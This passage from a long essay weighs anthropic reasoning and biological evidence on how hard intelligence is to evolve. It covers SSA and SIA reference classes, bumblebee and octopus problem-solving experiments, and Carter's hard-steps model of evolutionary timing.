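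### Conditioning on everything

A different proposal is to drop both rules and condition on everything we know. Neal's version, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, doesn't require a reference class. You take all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists somewhere.

Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA, because the more observers a universe contains, the better the chance that one of them has precisely your memories. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) apply the method to a prior that spreads belief evenly over many orders of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. A person who knows only that she exists, even one who has spent her life in a jail cell, becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above one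 in a thousand.

Brewer and colleagues consider this inappropriate and add a sampling step. They imagine a professor writing a program that will analyse its user's memories, without knowing which of the universe's observers the user will be. If the universe has *M* observers, you are *M* times as likely to exist somewhere in it, but only 1/*M* as likely to be the program's user. The two factors cancel, so your existence tells you only that the universe probably isn't one where we would expect no observers.

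The strength of that remaining evidence against Hard Intelligence depends on the size of the universe. If the universe were no larger than the part we can see, our existence would almost refute the hypothesis. If the universe is large enough that some civilisation is likely even if the hypothesis is true, our existence is almost no evidence against it, as under SSA.

We can apply the sampling step to planets too, by asking how likely octopus-level cognition is on an Earth-like planet, given that a random draw from the planets with human-level intelligence returned Earth. This question is clear and biology can help answer it, but the random draw is the same as Shulman's "SSA-civs" rule from the previous section. "Condition on everything" therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because people still have to decide whether to include a random draw and what to draw from.

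### Thomas's critique

Some philosophers doubt that selection effects of this kind distort evidence at all. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, criticises the idea that we underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as supervolcanoes because nobody would be alive to record a fatal one. Thomas argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it makes no difference in itself that we couldn't have had other evidence.

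Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption, and Jill, a Martian who knows the same history. Jack wouldn't exist if there had been a fatal eruption, but Jill would. Jill can obviously treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas concludes that Jack can too, because both know the same facts about Earth.

If the same reasoning worked for evolution, we could treat human intelligence as good evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, just as a Martian who had watched humans evolve could. But we have no equivalent of Jill, because a Martian able to think about this would belong to a second civilisation in the same solar system, which would be excellent evidence to any observer that intelligence evolves easily.

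The two cases also differ in which planets have observers. In the comments on a forum post of the same title by Rose (2024), Lukas Finnveden gives an example with two planets, each lasting up to two periods. The example starts with even odds on whether the risk of catastrophe after the first period is 1/2 or 1/10. An observer who is alive in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk to 38.5% under SSA, or 35.7% under SIA. The two rules give similar answers because even planets destroyed after the first period had observers during it. Finnveden notes that the gap could become much larger if the reference class included only observers in the second period. In the case of evolution, a reference class of human-level observers is restricted in the same way, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no such observers.

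In Thomas's own example of survivorship bias, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him little about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Our evidence from Earth is more like the first case, because we didn't pick Earth before we knew what would evolve on it.

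Thomas could reply that our beliefs should match known chances. If the chance that a planet like Earth produces humans is *p*, we should start with confidence *p* that Earth will, and the fact that it did would then be strong evidence for a high *p*. But Thomas defends this principle for normal situations, and it is hard to say what we should believe before taking our own existence into account. The critique gives us good reason to reject the slogan "we couldn't have observed anything else", but it doesn't refute the SSA calculation for intelligence, which relies on a random draw from planets with observers.

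### If insects are observers

Insects and fish evolved before any observers if an observer must be able to ask how it came to exist. But some philosophers think insects might be conscious, and Standish takes the widest reference class to be all conscious beings. If that class includes insects, the first premise of the milestone argument is false, because insect-level cognition did not evolve before observers.

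This moves the bias to an earlier stage of evolution. Every member of the wider class lives on a planet where evolution reached at least insect-level cognition, so we can't infer how hard that was from the fact that it happened on ours. But our existence is now evidence about the later stage, from insects to humans. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 living insects, compared with fewer than 10^10 humans. Suppose evolution gets from insects to humans on every planet with insects if this stage is easy, and on 1% of them if it is hard. Then about one observer in a billion is human in the easy case, and one in a hundred billion in the hard case. Finding that you are human therefore favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 100.

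The table shows how strongly finding ourselves human favours "easy" under each rule, assuming the stage succeeds on either 100% of planets ("easy") or 1%.

| Rule | Reaching insect level | Getting from insect level to human level |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, human-level observers only | 1 | 1 |
| SSA, insects included | 1 | about 100 |
| SIA | 100 | 100 |

According to Finnveden, SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA if the reference class includes a large enough background population whose size doesn't depend on the event in question. This explains the middle row, because insects are such a population for the later stage.

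An insect should arguably count for less than a human, and *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) suggests weighting observers by the size of their minds. But weighting by neurons would change little. Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high estimate is 10^24 insect neurons in the world, while 10^10 humans with 10^11 neurons each would have 10^21. Insects would still outweigh humans a thousand to one, and the factor would stay close to 100. Even if the insect estimate were ten times too high, the factor would be about 99.

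Standish reasons in the opposite direction, using the fact that we are human to infer which animals belong in the class. If all animals at least as large as ants were conscious, the chance of finding yourself in a body over 10 kilograms would be about 1 in 10,000. Standish concludes with 99% confidence that not all of these animals are conscious. The same argument gives only 90% confidence that not all mammals are conscious, which Standish considers too weak to rule anything out.

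But this reasoning favours a smaller reference class every time. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) calculates that, if we sample individual moments of experience, this reasoning multiplies the odds that only your present moment exists by about 3 × 10^17. Brewer and colleagues likewise find that such evidence best supports the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being. Since the same argument would also remove other people from the reference class, it is a poor reason to remove ants.

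Brewer and colleagues don't define the reference class by consciousness. One can learn about rocks in general by treating a particular rock as typical, without wondering whether it is conscious. They do require the class to be large enough for the question. To learn what share of the UK's population is Welsh, for example, you must treat yourself as drawn from at least the whole UK. By the same logic, someone who asks how often insect-level animals lead to humans has a reason to include the insects. They expect that changing the class wouldn't alter their conclusion that we can learn little from our existence, but it seems that it would for the stage from insects to humans.

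Repeated evolution is useful evidence whichever class of observers we choose. In the previous section's example of ten lineages, a success outside our own lineage favoured a 50% chance per lineage over a 1% chance by a factor of about 12. If insects are observers, we must take one success for granted, because every observer belongs to a lineage that succeeded. But no observer needs a second lineage to succeed, so the factor is still about 12. Under SIA, our own lineage's success also counts as evidence, which multiplies the factor by 50.

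## What evolved independently of our own ancestors

Observer selection guarantees that observers' ancestors evolved the abilities needed to be an observer, but it doesn't determine what evolved in other lineages. Those lineages are therefore close to a fair sample of how animals evolve from a small worm.

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently develop a similar trait. Shulman and Bostrom consider it first when they apply the Self-Sampling Assumption to the history of life.

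### Counting successes and failures

The earlier example with nine lineages counted only the extra successes. We can learn more by counting failures too. Suppose that three lineages besides our own descend from the worm, and that two of them reach insect-level cognition while one doesn't. Under the "easy" hypothesis each lineage has a 50% chance of getting there, and under the "hard" hypothesis the chance is 0.1%. If *p* is the chance per lineage, the probability of exactly two successes in three is:

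3 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)

The formula includes a factor of 3 because any of the three lineages could be the one that fails. It gives 0.375 for "easy" and about 0.000003 for "hard", so the evidence favours "easy" by a factor of about 125,000. Someone who initially thought "hard" was a thousand times more probable should now think "easy" is about 125 times more probable.

Our own lineage's success was certain under both hypotheses, so it multiplies the ratio by 1. Counting it as a third success would wrongly multiply the ratio by 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500, and push it above 62 million.

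| Successes among the three other lineages | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 99.7% | "Hard", by 8 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.3% | "Easy", by 125 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.0003% | "Easy", by 125,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.0000001% | "Easy", by 125 million |

The top row matters as much as the others. If we had found nothing more intelligent than a worm outside our own lineage, we would have had to move towards "hard". Looking at our own ancestors could never have given us a reason to do so.

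Real lineages are harder to count. The worm was also an ancestor of nematodes and earthworms, and biologists sort its living descendants into about 30 major groups, most of which have simple nervous systems. Picking out the two clever ones afterwards and ignoring the rest seems like cheating. Suppose instead that we count 30 lineages other than our own, two of which succeeded. A 50% chance of success per lineage then fits badly, because it predicts about 15 successes, and the evidence favours a 0.1% chance over it by a factor of about 1,000.

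Neither number fits well, though. The best fit is 1 in 15, which makes the observed outcomes about 660 times as likely as 0.1% does. Counting the failures greatly lowers our estimate for a single lineage, but if each of 30 lineages has a 1 in 15 chance, about seven planets in eight will still have at least one success.

Many of these failures may also have little to do with how hard the traits are to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can use more energy and slow an animal's growth, so natural selection often doesn't favour one. A clam that filters its food from the water would gain little from being able to find its way home. Its lineage is poor evidence about how hard navigation is to evolve, since selection may never have favoured it there.

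### Three brains from one worm

Shulman and Bostrom date the worm to at least 560 million years ago, which fits the molecular clock estimates discussed earlier. Insects and octopuses are slightly more closely related to each other than to us, but their lineages also separated very early, when their shared ancestor was probably still a small worm.

The nervous systems of vertebrates, insects and octopuses follow different plans. In vertebrates, a hollow cord runs along the back and widens into a brain at the front. In insects, the cord runs along the belly, with clusters of neurons for the different body segments, and most of the brain sits above the gullet. An octopus's brain surrounds its gullet, and about two-thirds of the animal's neurons are in its arms.

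The neuron counts also differ enormously. Shulman and Bostrom collected the figures for honeybees and smaller insects, and the bumblebee and human figures come from Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*. The zebrafish and octopus figures are standard rough estimates.

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Many of the smaller insects | possibly a few thousand |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 |
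| Ant | 250,000 |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million |
| Bumblebee | about 1 million |
| Zebrafish | about 10 million |
| Octopus | about 500 million |
| Human | about 86 billion |

Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. They probably acquired most of it long after their lineage separated from ours. The nautilus, a distant relative that still has an outer shell, has a plain ring of nerve tissue with few divisions, and the earliest cephalopods probably had something similar. The large, many-lobed brains of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish seem to have evolved later, perhaps because animals that had lost their shells needed other ways to escape from fish.

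Octopus-level cognition may therefore be hundreds of millions of years younger than the octopus lineage, though a late date wouldn't weaken it as evidence.

### What bumblebees can do

Neuron counts don't show what an animal can do, so the argument also needs evidence from behaviour. Much of the recent work on insects gives buff-tailed bumblebees tasks they wouldn't meet in nature, so that an inherited routine is unlikely to explain their success.

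Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, taught bees where a small ball belonged and then moved it away. To earn sugar water, a bee had to bring a ball back to that place. Some bees first watched a trained bee or a model bee do this. Others watched a "ghost" demonstration, in which a hidden magnet moved the ball, or saw no demonstration. *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* (Milius, 2017) reports that the 10 bees that had watched an expert score three times went on to succeed in almost every trial. The ghost demonstration helped less, and only a few bees solved the task without any demonstration.

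The bees also improved on what they had seen. Most of the successful observers used a ball closer to the goal than the one the expert had rolled, even if it was a different colour. Pure copying would have led them to the distant ball. The improvement need not require much understanding, because a bee that had learned only that a ball in the goal means sugar would also start with the nearest ball. The movement itself may not have been new. Dave Goulson, who studies bumblebees, told Milius that they drag nest material while walking backwards, as they did with the balls.

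Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a harder task, a puzzle box that opens in two steps. The bee must push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover the sugar. No bee opened a box in the three colonies that had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24. By contrast, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, found that some bees could open a one-step box without any demonstration.

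Training bees to open the two-step box was difficult. They wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, and a new bee took about two days to train. The researchers then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside trained ones. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

All five successful observers had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five observers had demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately, and none of those observers learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the unrewarded step close enough to the sugar for an observer following behind to associate the two. If so, these bees learned a complicated sequence through fairly ordinary association.

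The newest experiment is a bee version of a test from over a century ago, in which the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left boxes nearby. In *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues (2026) put an artificial flower on the ceiling of a chamber that was too low for a bee to fly in but too high for it to reach the flower from the floor. The intended solution was to roll a foam ball under the flower and climb onto it.

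In *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, Prisco reports that 75% of the bees that had already encountered both the flower and the ball succeeded. Bees that had encountered only the flower or neither object failed. A few bees tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling, a solution the researchers hadn't intended. Bhambore told Scientific American that the team couldn't record this as a success.

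Bumblebees like rolling balls, so a ball might end up under the flower by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a barrier that hid the flower from the ball's starting position. Most bees still succeeded. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports 16 out of 22, and Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) reports about 80%. In another version, bees first saw where the flower was and later had to push the ball into one of two compartments without seeing the flower. Bhambore and colleagues conclude that the bees were pursuing a goal and weren't just reacting to what was in front of them.

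The barrier makes accident and simple visual steering much less likely, but it is still unclear how much the bees' preparation helped them. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees had never been trained to roll the ball. This needs qualifying because, according to Prisco, the successful group had found the ball on top of the flower before the test and pushed it off to get the sugar. These bees had therefore already earned a reward by moving the ball, though never by moving it towards a flower.

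Olli Loukola, a senior author of the study, thinks the preparation only removed the bees' fear of the ball and gave them a reason to want the flower. The results from the two groups that failed don't show whether he is right, because those bees had neither got used to the ball nor been rewarded for pushing it. It would help to test bees that were used to the ball but had never moved it for a reward.

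Insect-level cognition, as defined earlier, requires only learning, navigation and flexible control of the body. The bumblebee experiments show that bees have these abilities, even if we interpret each result as conservatively as possible.

### Octopuses and fish

In 2016, Richter, Hochner and Kuba published a test of problem-solving in seven common octopuses. The octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped container with food inside. The researchers then placed the container behind a clear partition, and the octopuses had to get it out through a tight hole. To fit the container through, an octopus had to let go or push at the right moments as well as pull. Later versions changed the container's starting position, made the partition opaque, or varied the position at random.

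All seven octopuses mastered every version. Each change slowed them at first, but they adapted quickly. They practised each version until they met a set standard, so the test is better evidence of adaptable learning than of sudden insight. Still, a fixed habit wouldn't have been enough, and their ancestors had presumably never needed to pull L-shaped boxes through holes.

Fish can also do surprisingly well. In a 2012 experiment by Salwiczek, Bshary and colleagues, animals chose between two plates with the same food. The researchers took one plate away if the animal ate from the other first, so an animal could eat from both only by starting with the temporary plate. Adult cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, quickly learned to do this, and learned again when the researchers reversed the plates' roles. Most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans still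 hadn't learned to start with the temporary plate after 100 trials.

Wild cleaner wrasses face the same choice every day, because visiting fish leave if they have to wait, while fish that live nearby stay. Young cleaners failed the test, which suggests that the adults had learned a rule from experience on the reef. The adults' success therefore doesn't show that wrasses are cleverer than chimpanzees.

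As with other ray-finned fish, only abilities that evolved after the wrasse's lineage split from ours can count as independent. The wrasse's skill with temporary food may qualify, but its basic ability to learn probably doesn't, because the last common ancestor of wrasse and humans was already a fish that could presumably learn from rewards. Fish are therefore much weaker evidence than insects or octopuses about the evolution from worms to fish-level cognition.

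### The offshoot objection

In online discussions of AI, some people extend the earlier objection about clever relatives to all animals. They say we would see bees, crows and chimpanzees whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve, because any planet that produced humans would also have produced less intelligent offshoots.

Suppose insect-level cognition were extremely hard to evolve on some planet, but observers evolved there anyway by luck. One lineage would have made the breakthrough, and everything that branched off from it afterwards would have inherited the ability. The observers would therefore have many clever relatives, perhaps including counterparts of our chimpanzees, mice and fish. Lineages that branched off earlier would almost certainly lack this ability. They might include successful animals, but those animals would behave like worms, clams and sea urchins. A biologist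 on that planet could trace all the clever species back to one ancestor that was already clever.

Chimpanzees may have inherited their abilities from an ancestor they share with us. Shared ancestry can't explain the abilities of bees and octopuses in the same way, because bees, octopuses and vertebrates split from one another while their nervous systems were still extremely primitive. If these abilities were hard to evolve, we would be very unlikely to see them in bees and octopuses.

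How independent they are depends on how simple the worm was. Some biologists doubt that it had a brain. If it did have a small brain that could learn a little, and some lineages, such as clams, later lost it, then bees and octopuses inherited a brain that could already learn. They probably inherited at least some ability to learn, since even sea anemones, which have no brain, can learn to ignore a harmless touch. But finding the way home across several kilometres takes much more than that, and each lineage seems to have evolved most of the additional ability separately.

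### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

Animals that behave alike may have brains that work differently, which Shulman and Bostrom consider an important caveat. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt its algorithm to other tasks. Similarly, octopuses or crows may rely on algorithms that work well at their own level but are hard to build on. If so, the fact that those algorithms evolved easily would be weak evidence about how easily an intelligence like ours evolves.

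Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, raises a similar question for biology, arguing that what matters is how insects achieve "marvelous feats", not whether they do. An insect might succeed by linking a few cues to a reward. The puzzle-box bees probably did something like this, and bees sometimes prefer simple methods even when they have better ones. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a study in which bumblebees learned a rule about the relation between objects. After extensive training, they dropped the rule and instead repeated a choice if it had just been rewarded and changed it if it hadn't.

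Other tests make bees look less mechanical. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* describes earlier work by Martin-Ordas, who showed wild bees a pair of objects, one of which carried sugar. The bees then had to find the matching object in a second pair. They spontaneously looked for the one in the corresponding position, even when the other one looked more like the object that had carried sugar. A bee that had learned only what the sugary object looked like would have chosen wrongly.

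This doubt about mechanisms can greatly weaken the toy calculation. Let *d* be the probability that bees and octopuses use mechanisms that evolve easily but can't be extended. Suppose that such mechanisms would turn up in two of the three lineages as often as the "easy" hypothesis predicts, with a probability of 0.375. If "easy" and "hard" now refer to mechanisms that can be extended, the ratio in favour of "easy" becomes:

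0.375 ÷ (*d* × 0.375 + (1 − *d*) × 0.000003)

Unless *d* is tiny, this ratio is approximately 1 ÷ *d*. A 1% doubt cuts it from 125,000 to about 100, and a 20% doubt cuts it to 5. More clever lineages would hardly raise it, since the same doubt would apply to them. In the lecture slides, Shulman likewise judges that evolutionary data should change our views under the "SSA-civs" rule, but that the likelihood ratios aren't extreme and the answer still depends on our prior beliefs.

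The best way to strengthen the evidence is therefore to find out how these brains work. Hochner, Shomrat and Fiorito reviewed experiments on the octopus brain in 2006 and found that its learning centre is laid out much like those of vertebrates. Its connections also grow stronger with use and stay that way. Insects have a learning centre with a comparable arrangement, in which relatively few inputs fan out to a large number of small neurons. If evolution arrived at this design several times, there may be few good ways for animals to learn, and our own brains are less likely to be of a special kind. However, these animals may have inherited some of the similarity from the worm that was their common ancestor, which would make it weaker evidence.

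We can't tell from the history of insects and octopuses whether their ways of thinking would have kept improving in larger or longer-lived animals. None of them has built a civilisation, but their bodies and lives would have held them back even if their brains could be extended. Insects breathe through networks of air tubes and have external skeletons, both of which may limit their body size and therefore their brain size. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and die soon after breeding, so they have little time to use what they learn and no chance to teach it to their young.

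### The stage that this evidence covers

Insects and octopuses mainly constrain the second of the four factors listed earlier, the chance of getting from nervous systems to insect-level or fish-level cognition. The starting point is a small worm with neurons on an Earth-like planet, from which many lineages descend. Octopuses may also bear on the third factor, depending on how they compare with crows and apes.

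Leaving aside the doubt about mechanisms, two successes among 30 lineages are about 5,800 times more likely if the chance of at least one success is 87%, the best estimate, than if it is 1%. But they are only about 6 times more likely at 87% than at 30%. From this rough comparison, we can be fairly confident that this stage isn't a one-in-a-million fluke, but we can't tell whether most such planets complete it.

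These factors shrink, as the toy ratio did, once we include the doubt about mechanisms again. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that bees and octopuses are dead ends, even the comparison with 1% gives a factor of at most about 5.

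## What the hard-steps model says about the gaps between milestones

Counting repeats only works for abilities that evolved more than once. Complex cells and human-level intelligence each have a single known origin on Earth, so researchers have tried to judge the difficulty of such steps by their timing instead. The hard-steps model uses the gaps between steps, which can be informative even though an early date alone doesn't show that a step was easy.

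A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable window, the period during which a planet can support the life in question. Most planets never complete such a step. The model describes the expected history of the few that do.

### Carter's argument

The model comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, whose 1983 paper *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* started from a coincidence. Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. These figures agree to within a factor of two, but there is no obvious reason why they should be even roughly similar, since one depends on mutation and selection and the other on how fast a star uses up its hydrogen.

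Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out the three possibilities that Carter compared. They concern the time evolution would typically need to produce observers like us if it had no deadline:

1. It is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime. In that case we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
2. It is about the same as the Sun's lifetime. This fits the dates, but only by accepting the coincidence.
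3. It is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Nearly all planets then run out of time. The few that succeed must do so before the deadline, and probably not long before it, so observers should expect to see the coincidence.

Carter chose the third, which implies that intelligent life is rare even on planets like Earth.

The argument is weakest where it rejects the second possibility, that evolution typically needs a few billion years. Shulman and Bostrom explain that this rejection depends on starting with a very broad range of guesses. If the typical time could be anything from a thousand years to a trillion trillion, we initially give very little probability to a time between one and ten billion years. Someone with a biological reason to expect a few billion years could reasonably keep the second possibility. Carter also assumed that evolution did not have to wait until recently for suitable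 conditions on Earth, which some geologists dispute.

We can reject the first possibility with more confidence. Shulman considers a case in which intelligence appeared in the first 1% of the habitable window, which we would take as strong evidence that it evolves easily. It actually appeared about four-fifths of the way through, so we should conclude that its evolution is at least not very easy.

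### Five locks and one hour

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used an example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, to illustrate how a deadline affects the timing of hard steps. Someone picks five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations they have tried. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. With unlimited time, you could make a good guess about which lock was which from how long each took to open.

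Now each person has one hour to open all five locks in order, and you hear only about those who succeed, roughly one in ten thousand. In Hanson's example of a success, the locks took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took about as long as they usually do. The other three all took nearly the same time, although the hardest of them is a hundred times harder than the easiest.

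Across many successful attempts, the third lock takes an average of about 0.20 hours to open, and the fourth and fifth take about 0.24 hours each, with about 0.24 hours left at the end. If the last lock normally took a million years to open, successes would be extremely rare, but in those cases it would still open in about a quarter of an hour.

A biologist can use a step's duration to identify an easy step, but not to estimate how difficult a hard one was. For example, complex cells took over a billion years to evolve, but a biologist can't tell from this whether they usually take ten billion years or ten trillion.

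### From locks to gaps

The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Suppose that evolution must complete *n* hard steps in order within a window of length *T*, and that step *i* takes *a*ᵢ years on average once the previous step is complete. If the chance per year is constant, the chance of completing the step in any particular short interval d*t* is about d*t* ÷ *a*ᵢ. Strictly, we should also multiply by the chance that it didn't happen earlier, but for a hard step that chance is always close to 1. The probability that the steps happen at *n* particular dates is therefore about:

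(d*t*)ⁿ ÷ (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The dates do not appear in this expression, so every set of *n* dates in the right order is equally likely. Hard steps fall within the window like *n* darts thrown at random along a line and numbered from left to right. The steps' difficulties determine how often a planet succeeds, but they cancel out when we look only at successes.

Suppose there are five steps and each takes, on average, ten times as long as the window. Adding up all the possible dates for the steps gives a success rate of 1 ÷ (5! × 10⁵), or about one planet in 12 million. If one of the steps were a million times harder, the rate would fall to one in 12 trillion, but the histories of the successful planets would look the same.

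Three results follow from the picture of the darts:

- All *n* darts land before time *t* with probability (*t* ÷ *T*)ⁿ. With many steps, success therefore tends to come late.
- The darts cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including the time left over at the end. If we bend the line into a circle, the join acts like one more dart, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. All the pieces therefore follow the same distribution, and their average length is *T* ÷ (*n* + 1).
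- The first piece is longer than *d* only if every dart lands beyond *d*, which has probability (1 − *d* ÷ *T*)ⁿ. The same is true of every other piece.

The chance that a given gap is shorter than *d* is therefore:

1 − (1 − *d* ÷ *T*)ⁿ

*Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) credits Hanson with the idea of testing accounts of Earth's history against this equal average spacing. The gaps are equal only on average, but on any one planet they vary widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as their mean.

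Cancer researchers have used the hard-steps model since 1953, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, so around 40% of people develop cancer. The risk rises with age as a power law, as the model predicts. Cancer researchers can compare millions of patients, but we know of only one planet with observers.

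### How many hard steps there were

A reasonable estimate of Earth's habitable window is 5.5 billion years, of which 4.4 billion have passed and 1.1 billion remain. Observers have therefore appeared 80% of the way through. In the model, observers appear at least this early on 0.8ⁿ of the planets where they evolve, where n is the number of hard steps. For seven steps that is 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's 1998 calculation.

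The table also compares how well each number of steps predicts an arrival close to the 80% mark, with one step set to 1.

| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth | Fit to Earth's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 7% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.0009 |

Four and five steps fit equally well, and no other number fits better. But the peak is very broad, since one step and twelve steps each fit half as well. The calculation mainly rules out large numbers. If the path to human intelligence had involved hundreds of separate unlikely steps, spread over the last few billion years, observers would nearly always appear just before the end of the window, but we appeared earlier than that.

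Published estimates of the number of hard steps vary mainly because researchers disagree about how long Earth will stay habitable. In 1983 Carter thought Earth had about five billion habitable years left and concluded that there was at least one hard step but probably no more than two. Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable much sooner. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised the estimate to between four and eight, preferring five, or six if life began on Mars and then came here. Watson, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, also assumed about a billion remaining years and put the number below ten, with a best guess of four.

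The remaining time is still uncertain. Mills and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the biosphere, or at least land plants. The best-fitting number of hard steps drops to three if 1.9 billion years remain, and rises to nine if some other event would have ended complex life in 500 million years.

Other researchers also use earlier gaps. Hanson and colleagues use the 1.1 billion years remaining and the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and the first life. Setting each equal to the average gap gives 3.9 steps from the first and 12.5 from the second, and they choose a middle estimate of at least six. But a single gap is a poor estimate of the average, and the second calculation assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. If it was an easy one, its speed has no bearing on the number of hard steps. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*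 (2011) finds that a seven-step history fits Earth badly, because the first three proposed steps came too close together, and that fewer than seven steps fit best.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) assume two, three or four transitions and use their dates to estimate how long each one usually takes. Their prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of this time, from the doubling time of a bacterium to ten billion billion years. With three transitions, over 90% of the resulting probability falls on rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence.

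That result depends heavily on how many extremely slow rates the prior allows, because, as the lock example suggests, the dates fit those rates just as well as moderately slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that, in the three-transition version, an optimist could give even 10% probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of arising only by assuming in advance that no transition takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They consider that limit unrealistically low. They also note that the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse their conclusion.

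### Which gaps are too short

If a stretch of history contained a hard step that became possible only when the stretch began, that step took no longer than the stretch. The table applies the formula for gaps to the milestones and shows how often a hard step would be that quick on successful planets with a window of 5.5 billion years.

| Stretch | Length (millions of years) | With 2 hard steps | With 5 | With 10 |
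|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems to insect or fish level, short estimate | 20 | 0.7% | 2% | 4% |
| The same, middle estimate | 100 | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| The same, long estimate | 200 | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| Nervous systems to humans | 600 | 21% | 44% | 68% |
| Split from chimpanzees to humans | 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the middle column, a hard step to insect-level cognition would take 100 million years or less on only 9% of successful planets, so the short gap is some evidence against a hard step there. The 600 million years from the first nervous systems to humans are quite compatible with a hard step, because 44% of hard steps would take less time. Only about one hard step in 200 would be as short as six million years.

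The argument from timing is much stronger for the period since our split from chimpanzees than for the evolution of the first insect or fish brains. Shorter gaps provide stronger evidence, and the most recent gap is by far the shortest.

However, the figures apply only if the step first became possible at the start of the stretch. That is a reasonable assumption for insect-level cognition, since an animal can't have a brain before there are neurons. But no obvious precondition for human intelligence appeared when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The last step towards it may already have been possible for apes or earlier mammals, tens of millions of years ago or more. If so, the step could have happened in the last few million years without being unusually fast.

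Under the model, we should expect a hard step close to the present, because observers appear as soon as the last step is complete. Carter takes that step to be the development of the large brain that observers need. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that *at most one* hard step has occurred since the split. The 0.5% figure applies to a second hard step, which would have to start and finish within the same 6 million years. Shulman reaches a similar conclusion for the whole period since the first primates. A hard step that could begin only once primates existed would have had 55 to 85 million years to finish, and 5% to 7% of hard steps are that quick.

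The hard part could also have come earlier and gone unnoticed. *Computation complexity of AGI design* considers a scenario in which intelligence consists of two modules. A hard module, which contains most of the complexity, appears by luck long before humans do. An easy module then develops by ordinary selection and produces the visible differences between chimpanzees and us. This resembles Shulman's suggestion that our worm-like ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system.

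If there were only about five hard steps, and we are confident that the origin of life, complex cells and animals account for three of them, then few could have occurred in the evolution of brains. This argument depends on that confidence, because if the origin of life was easy, another of the five could have occurred elsewhere, possibly in the evolution of brains.

Sequences of hard steps are easier to rule out than single ones. If there were five hard steps in all, the chance that two successive ones would both fit into the 100 million years between the first neurons and insect-level cognition is about 0.3%. The chance that two would fit into the 600 million years between the first neurons and humans is about 10%. So even if one hard step separates worms from insects, several in a row are unlikely.

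### What the 9% is worth

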